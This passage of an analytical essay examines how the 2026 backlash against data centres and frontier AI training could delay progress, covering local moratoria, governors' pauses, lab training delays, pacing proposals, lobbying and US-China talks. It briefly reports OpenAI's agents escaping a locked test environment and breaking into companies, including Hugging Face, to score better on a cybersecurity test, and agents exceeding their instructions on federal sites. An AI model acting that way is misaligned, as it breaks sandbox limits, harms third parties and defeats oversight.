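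The measures vary in strength. Some last only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one in Kansas bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts of power. A single building for a frontier developer can draw several hundred megawatts, so such a cap amounts to a ban on frontier training, though only in one town.

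The governors' races affected much larger areas. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*, reported that the winners in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had promised to stop or pause construction, and that those in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. The market intelligence company Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had ordered or promised a pause. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, reported that developers plan 158.6 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in those states, 41 per cent of the national total. Texas alone accounts for 88.4 GW. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 10 GW.

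None of these governors promised a permanent ban. Amy Acton, who won in Ohio, would let a project go ahead if the developer used union labour, paid all its utility costs and brought its own energy. Most winning candidates campaigned on making data centres pay for their effects on the grid, according to Rystad Energy. A governor who would approve a data centre on conditions like these evidently does not regard building one as taboo. Some governors may also fail to get what they want, since Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio.

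### Why most local bans delayed nothing

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres, checked each local moratorium against the records of thousands of projects. It reported in October 2026 that more than 300 moratoria were likely to delay only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026).

| | Capacity |
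|---|---|
| Projects in areas with a local moratorium | about 20 GW |
| Likely delay from local moratoria | about 1.5 GW |
| Likely delay from New York's statewide pause | 0.8 GW |
| Total likely delay | about 2.3 GW |
| Capacity due to come online in 2027 | 38 GW |

A moratorium usually stops a local authority from accepting new applications but leaves existing approvals in place. It can delay a data centre only if it covers the site and the type of building, is in force when the developer needs a permit, and cannot be avoided. Even then, it adds no delay if something else, such as a lawsuit or a late transformer delivery, is already holding the project up for as long.

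Few moratoria met all these conditions. Michigan's 45 moratoria affected almost no planned capacity. A Google campus there sits on industrial land already zoned for data processing. SpaceX plans to build on land that Brownsville, Texas, had removed from its city limits, so the city's moratorium does not apply. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had filed for permission. The pause pushed the decision into 2027, but NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

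Many towns probably passed bans because a neighbouring town had a project or because they feared that one would come. Those bans may still deter new projects. Archie Hall, a journalist at The Economist whom SemiAnalysis quoted, thought this was the larger risk, though he guessed that moratoria would change where companies build more than whether they build.

The audit left out the Texas permit freeze, which was still in force, and it covered only known projects, so it could not find those that developers never announced. It may also have missed bans. Burke, in *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*, counted more than 500 in force at the start of August, over 150 of them passed in July. But even hundreds of extra bans would not change the result much if they were in places where nobody plans to build.

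SemiAnalysis has disagreed with gloomier forecasters before. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February the data firm Sightline Climate warned that half of the world's data centres due in 2026 might be late, because of shortages of power and equipment as well as opposition. SemiAnalysis replied that over six months its forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1 per cent for sites that the largest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for sites they lease.

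### What has happened since the election

The promised pauses mostly threaten projects that have not started. Just after the election, Cleanview counted 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide. Its *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), published later in November, puts the figure at 58 GW, nearly as much as the 65 GW in operation.

Cleanview also used satellite images to date the start of construction at each site. Developers started building 8.4 GW of capacity from July to September, down 28 per cent from the record 11.7 GW of the previous quarter. The fall coincided with the wave of local bans and the pauses in New York and Texas, but the total was still 55 per cent higher than a year earlier. In October developers started another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly figure on record.

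A reader of Cleanview's newsletter pointed out that three very large buildings made up more than a third of October's total. If work on them had begun a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been 14 per cent. The number of buildings also fell, from 96 to 65, so large sites don't explain the whole fall. It might reflect the opposition, or just a pause after a record spring.

Rystad Energy, a consultancy, made its forecast after Texas lifted the permit freeze. If Hinojosa's moratorium lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad expects about 3 GW of capacity to be delayed. If the pauses continue for another year, American capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. Rystad expects developers to add about 49 GW over 2029 and 2030, so the missing 7 GW equals three to four months of construction at that pace. Most of that 7 GW would be running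 by the end of 2030.

The consultancy thinks tougher financial terms will outlast the pauses. From January, Virginia will require data centres that sign new power contracts to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in security per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt site. These terms may deter speculative developers, but companies that rent capacity to OpenAI or Anthropic are more likely to accept them.

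### How long the delay might be

The formula for a single lost input gives a rough idea of what these losses could mean for AI. Suppose that computing power doubles each year and the backlash removes 6 per cent of it, which is SemiAnalysis's 2.3 GW as a share of 38 GW. The delay is

d = −ln(0.94) / ln(2) = 0.089 years

or about a month. Suppose instead that the country permanently loses 41 per cent of its computing power and nobody replaces it. The delay is then 0.76 years, or about nine months. If computing power grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models, the two delays shrink to about two weeks and four months.

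The 41 per cent covers only planned data centres, not the computing power already running. The nine-month figure also depends on all nine states refusing every project for good, which is far more than anyone has promised, and on every project otherwise succeeding. Many would not succeed anyway. Goldman Sachs expects only half of planned capacity to appear in the near term, and first-time developers are building almost half of what is on the way, according to The Week's *Data centers*. They face shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections. Rystad found that slow construction will delay nearly a third of the capacity it expects in 2027 and 2028 beyond the planned year, far more than the pauses will.

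Developers can also move their projects. If they rebuilt half of the lost 41 per cent elsewhere, the delay would fall from nine months to four. Tract needed only to find a site with less opposition in the same part of Arizona. Companies can also go abroad, although they may meet opposition there. Google, for example, halted work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

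The effect on frontier progress also depends on who loses the computing power. Developers use some of their chips to train models and run experiments, and others to answer customers' requests. A laboratory that received 6 per cent less computing power than it expected could protect its training runs by limiting free users, raising prices or outbidding smaller companies. It might then lose revenue, which would limit its later training. But if a laboratory had designed a site for one very large training run, a delay to that site could matter more than its size alone would indicate.

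Better algorithms would shorten the delay further. Epoch AI's best guess is that they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability tenfold each year. If chips also double each year, effective computing power grows 20-fold a year, and a 41 per cent loss delays progress by about two months. This assumes that researchers would find better algorithms just as quickly with fewer chips. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, they would find them more slowly.

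Both estimates could be too low. The formula assumes a single loss, but opponents may keep winning. If they removed a further 6 per cent every year, computing power would grow 1.88-fold annually instead of doubling, and a milestone five years away would arrive about six months late. A strict moratorium in a large state could also have a much larger effect than hundreds of local ones. One of the audit's researchers said SemiAnalysis would worry about a rule that blocked even data centres with their own power supply, and gave Texas as an example.

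### The fall in share prices

A backlash can also slow construction by frightening investors. On 5 November, two days after the vote, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by more than 4 per cent and the Nasdaq 100, which contains many technology companies, fell by 6.4 per cent, erasing $2.3 trillion in market value. Stock and Thornton attribute the fall to expectations of tighter regulation. If they are right, investors reacted much as Miller's argument about regulatory risk implies.

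Politics was only one of the causes. Reuters reported that investors also worried about how companies would finance their spending on AI and whether it would pay off. Shares in chip companies had already fallen by more than 10 per cent in October, according to 24/7 Wall St., and fell by more than 10 per cent again in November. Investors may have expected the Democrats to do well, but hardly anyone had expected the governor's race in Texas to be close. The timing counts slightly against a political explanation, since most of the results were known on Wednesday but shares did not plunge until Thursday.

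In the first years of the boom, the large technology companies paid for data centres mostly from the profits of their other businesses, but they have begun to rely more on borrowing. Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle together issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025 and almost $200 billion in 2026 by the time of a pre-election post on the blog Interconnected. Their lenders could charge higher interest if they feared that a governor might leave a half-planned site without a permit.

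Demand was strong before the election. Customers leased a record 18 GW of data centre capacity worldwide in the third quarter, and three of the four busiest markets were in Texas, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). Some customers may have been hurrying to secure sites that already had permission. UA.News' *Winners of US gubernatorial elections promise to limit data centers* (2026) reports that the analyst Dan Ives thought the results could force companies to build more slowly. A month later, there is little evidence of whether they will.

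The restrictions help some investors. Owners of existing data centres face fewer new competitors, and National Law Review says they may be able to charge higher rents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the backlash could raise their costs even if they lose no capacity.

### Frontier progress during the backlash

Frontier models improved faster in 2026, while opposition to data centres spread. METR calculated in November that OpenAI's pretraining loss (its models' error in predicting text) has been falling about seven times faster than before.

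More computing power alone would not normally produce this pattern. Under standard scaling laws, loss L depends on training compute C roughly as

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L₀ is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error above L₀. Each improvement is therefore smaller than the last, and loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows steadily. OpenAI must have found better methods or data, or increased its compute much faster than before.

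The analysis covers one company, and lower loss does not translate directly into more useful abilities. But METR's separate estimate for Anthropic, based on benchmark scores, also shows progress speeding up. Opposition to data centres did not stop frontier progress in 2026.

The opposition could still have caused a month's delay without anyone noticing. It has also had little time to take effect. When companies decided to build the data centres that opened in 2026, opponents had blocked only a few projects. The sites they blocked in 2026 would mostly have opened in 2028 or later. If the new governors' pauses work, the number of construction starts in Texas, Ohio and Georgia should decline well before 2028.

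## Political pressure on frontier training, in the United States and abroad

The November votes on data centres may limit the computing power that developers have in 2028, but none of them was about training. OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training in 2026, but their own executives made those decisions and gave safety as the reason.

### From the employees' letter to the training delays

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said the break-in at one of them, Hugging Face, had forced his company to pause training.

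A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and argued that competition made it very hard for any company or country to do so alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, so the letter had some support within management.

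Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, democratic countries to limit the rate of progress together, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman backed him but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

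OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume only once it had better safeguards and that it expected to pause again (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026).

Anthropic then moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment (making the model do what its developers intend). Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

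Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with five principles for a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. Regulators could block a model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities, and companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

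OpenAI made its own proposal in the same month. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they could monitor AI well enough, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He would set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If L is the model's average prediction error,

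perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that limits should apply to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game perplexity. He also thought the limit would push them towards training methods that perplexity does not capture.

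### How much time these steps take away

Anthropic's delay holds back the world's most capable AI only until a competitor catches up. If its nearest competitor is three weeks behind, a six-week delay sets the frontier back by three weeks at most. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

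A legal waiting period would apply to every American developer. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Research would not stop in the meantime, because the company could keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days costs

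delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

| The new model's effect on research speed | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore delay developers little today and much more if AI took over most of the research. Amodei intends this effect and compares the rule to the control rod in a reactor. But a 90-day wait would still allow up to four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI similarly objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

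Outsiders also can't easily check the delays. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month when it published the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so it probably did postpone something.

### Whether public condemnation moved the companies

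The timing suggests that events inside the laboratories mattered more than public opinion. Opinion hardly changed in YouGov's polls between May and October, but during that period AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

Amodei's stated reasons fit this. He wrote that he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He mentioned the public only later in the essay, where he argued that society should have a say and that slower progress would leave time for debate.

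The election results cannot have caused Anthropic's training delay either, because the company filed its prospectus on 26 October, eight days before the vote. But executives could have anticipated the results from polls, and anyone who feared new laws would have good reason to talk about safety instead. OpenAI's September pause came so soon after an embarrassing disclosure that concern for its reputation may also have played a part.

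Employees probably had more influence than the public. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became interested in the practice after candidates told them this. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is a milder version of what Miller expected, since companies that need scarce staff have to care what those staff think is right. However, the July signatories stayed in their jobs. Like the researchers who resigned, they mostly wrote about danger, and few of them seem to think the work is wrong in itself.

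Politicians have come closest to demanding an outright prohibition. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until federal rules exist. They define superintelligence partly by its ability to dominate people or overthrow the government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). So even this bill rests largely on a judgement about risk. A more moderate bipartisan bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development in response to "imminent catastrophic risk".

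Neither bill has become law. The lawmakers who wrote what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI apparently don't expect legislation to be enough. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they told the laboratories that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But companies may need government help even for that, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

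### President Trump's changing statements

On 14 September President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Less than two weeks later he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Yet on 29 September he presented an accord in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, nobody can enforce it.

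On the same day, Trump ordered the federal executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said he thought the new name was more accurate, whereas the scientists Kempner studied had changed their vocabulary to escape a stigma. He also told the audience, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

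In early November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

He therefore softened his tone but kept his policy voluntary. Public worry may well have contributed to the softer tone, because an election was approaching and about eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. The accord let him respond to those voters without slowing anyone down.

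### Lobbying, election money and the charge of regulatory capture

The industry started organising before most of the public did. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. AI companies are thus on both sides, which weakens the industry's resistance to regulation and means that a developer is helping to fund its own critics.

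The industry's allies have repeatedly tried to override state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed the plan, and Amodei called it too blunt, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

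Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in the autumn of 2026 that would have replaced some state rules on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it foresaw a disaster in the near future that would cause more than $1 billion in losses or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The commerce department would also have needed a federal judge in Washington to agree, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

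Safety advocates were furious. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi accused Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than it wanted enforcement against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI was more generous at first, reasoning that a company might reasonably not trust the president with emergency powers. By the end of November he was saying that Anthropic had to be judged by its lobbying rather than its essays.

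On 30 November Amodei called for a much stronger law and for states to remain free to go further. If criticism of the draft led to this change, outside pressure did influence a frontier company, although it came from a small group of specialists and not from an angry public. So far the company has changed its stated position, but nobody yet knows which bill it will lobby for.

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei asked for a slower race while his company was winning it. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that companies could keep acting dangerously with an official "stamp of approval". This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it.

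A broader version of the charge implies that public alarm about AI could backfire. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe the reaction to AI as an inverted moral panic. In an ordinary moral panic, respectable people exaggerate the threat from an unpopular group. Here, they argue, the heads of AI companies spread the alarm themselves, because claiming that a product could end civilisation also makes it sound powerful. In their view, protesters who treat "AI" as a single menacing thing help to advertise it and draw attention away from the people who decide what to build.

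Some evidence supports this. Jungherr and colleagues, for example, found that fear of AI can go with slightly greater support for its military use. But the argument works best for claims about AI's power. An investor might be impressed to hear that a model is dangerous, but probably not that its makers exploit children or steal from artists.

Share prices don't show whether AI companies profit from public alarm. Anthropic's rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the training delay became news, but index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Technology shares fell after the November elections, perhaps partly from fear of rules imposed on companies. Even if companies profit from alarm they can manage, alarm that leads to such rules may still hurt them.

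### Attacks on people and property

In April 2026 an attacker targeted Altman's home in San Francisco, and someone fired at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention acid-filled balloons thrown at a data centre site in Amsterdam and vandalism at an AI research institute in Montréal.

Most research suggests that such acts reduce support for a cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Counties near peaceful protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. He used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, because rain keeps people indoors but has no other obvious link to how they vote. He found that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and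 Chloe Kovacheff (2020), people who read about extreme protests identified less with the protesters and supported their movement less.

One exception is the Los Angeles riot of 1992, after which local support for spending on public schools rose. But a riot by thousands of people with a well-known grievance is very different from an attack on one man's home. Public unease about AI remained high after the April attacks, but that doesn't show that the attacks helped, because people can dislike both AI and its violent opponents.

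### Attitudes outside the United States

Luccioni and LaCroix report protests against AI in India, Britain and France, and a temporary halt to data centre construction in Thailand. But hostility varies widely by country. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

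China, which Pew left out, appears to be among the countries most enthusiastic about AI. When the polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, people there may hesitate to criticise something the government promotes, and both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. But these problems can't easily explain a gap of 44 percentage points.

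Europe has no leading AI developer, but its public opinion could still affect frontier training because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the Ipsos survey, only 36 per cent of Dutch respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks. If a moral backlash led the Netherlands to withhold those machines from all buyers, it would restrict developers in every country. So far the Dutch government has restricted sales to China for security reasons and under American pressure, not because of moral objections to AI.

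The Pope probably has the widest reach of any moral authority. Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) reports that in October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that the world needs institutions to apply ethical principles it mostly knows already. He was asking them to build AI responsibly, not to stop building it. A stronger condemnation might influence Catholic voters and employees in the West, but it would probably have less effect in China, where fewer than 1% of people are Catholic.

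### Talks between the United States and China

At a meeting in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Their governments also set up a hotline for reporting incidents. At a second meeting in November, according to the US Treasury secretary, the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included that promise.

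Judging by Jungherr and colleagues' survey in both countries, the only moral objection to AI that the two publics clearly share is to machines that kill without human control. But a rule about weapons limits how armies use AI without restricting the training of frontier models.

### What happens if one country stops

Amodei and Trump disagree about regulation, but both argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best Chinese model that anyone can download only about three months behind the best commercially available models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably larger.

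Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The world's frontier would still fall behind schedule after that if Chinese developers worked more slowly. Let G be the gap in months, T the time the Americans would have needed to reach some milestone, and v the speed of Chinese progress as a share of American speed. The milestone then arrives late by

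delay = G + T × (1/v − 1)

With Chinese developers 9 months behind and a milestone two years away, the delay is 9 months if they match American speed, 19 months if they progress at 70 per cent of that speed, and 33 months at half.

This is why Amodei combines slower development with stricter export controls. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese use of foreign data centres over the internet. Such controls could have a large effect. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses access to chips overseas. With a wider lead, American companies could be more careful.

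The same controls could make a joint halt harder to negotiate. China would have to believe that the United States wanted everyone to be safe, even while it was cutting off China's chips. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, out of similar distrust.

People who favour an agreement argue that restraint at home has to come first, because nobody will trust a country that asks others to stop while it races ahead. There is some historical support for this. The United States banned most CFC sprays about a decade before the Montreal Protocol, and Nixon gave up biological weapons three years before the treaty against them. But the Soviet Union secretly broke that treaty, so one country's restraint can encourage an agreement but doesn't ensure that others will comply with it.

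Scher and colleagues therefore rely on verification. In their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervises those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. These limits are very strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

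If moral stigma grew in both countries, it could help create that will. The surveys suggest that at present it would put pressure mainly on the United States, where it could lead to the pause that Scher and colleagues expect to last six months.

### How long restraint remains possible

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and his colleagues. People there have long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett lists 15 ways governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and judges how reversible each one is.

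| How hard to reverse | Examples from Barnett's list |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible (5) | Better algorithms; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult (6) | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible (4) | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |

These are his own judgements, and he has an interest in urging governments to act soon. But the technical part of the argument doesn't depend on his view of extinction. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. In July 2026 an open letter defended the release of models that anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it but said it had never called for a ban on such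 models.

Opponents of training currently need to influence a handful of companies with enormous data centres, but once a dangerous model had spread, they would have to influence everyone who owns a small cluster of chips. Stigma could still discourage respectable firms from using the model, but it would do little to deter criminals or hostile governments.

Better algorithms would also wear away any legal limit on training. Suppose that a dangerous model would take C operations to train today, the law allows M, and better algorithms reduce the need by a factor r each year. The model becomes legal to train after

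t = ln(C/M) / ln(r)

If training a model to a given capability now takes a thousand times more compute than the limit allows, more efficient algorithms would bring it under the limit in 6.3 years at a threefold improvement each year, 3 years at tenfold, and 1.7 years at sixtyfold. Barnett reports that published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold. A government could lower the limit repeatedly, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

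In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development a good deal. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

The forecasters changed their minds sharply, which is a reason for caution. Previously, even the one who expected such AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory, and such estimates vary widely. They could change their minds back just as quickly if the acceleration stopped.

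In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Earlier restraints mostly support his view that governments act slowly. They agreed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, though only two years after the ozone hole was reported. The campaign against land mines took most of the 1990s.

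The American political calendar is not much faster. The new Congress and the new governors take office in January 2027. Until January 2029, any federal law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could replace the best researchers before the next presidential election.

Some decisions are much quicker. OpenAI paused training within hours of a disclosure, and biologists stopped their riskiest genetic experiments within months of Berg's letter in 1974. In both cases, the people doing the work stopped because they themselves were worried about a danger they expected to bring under control.
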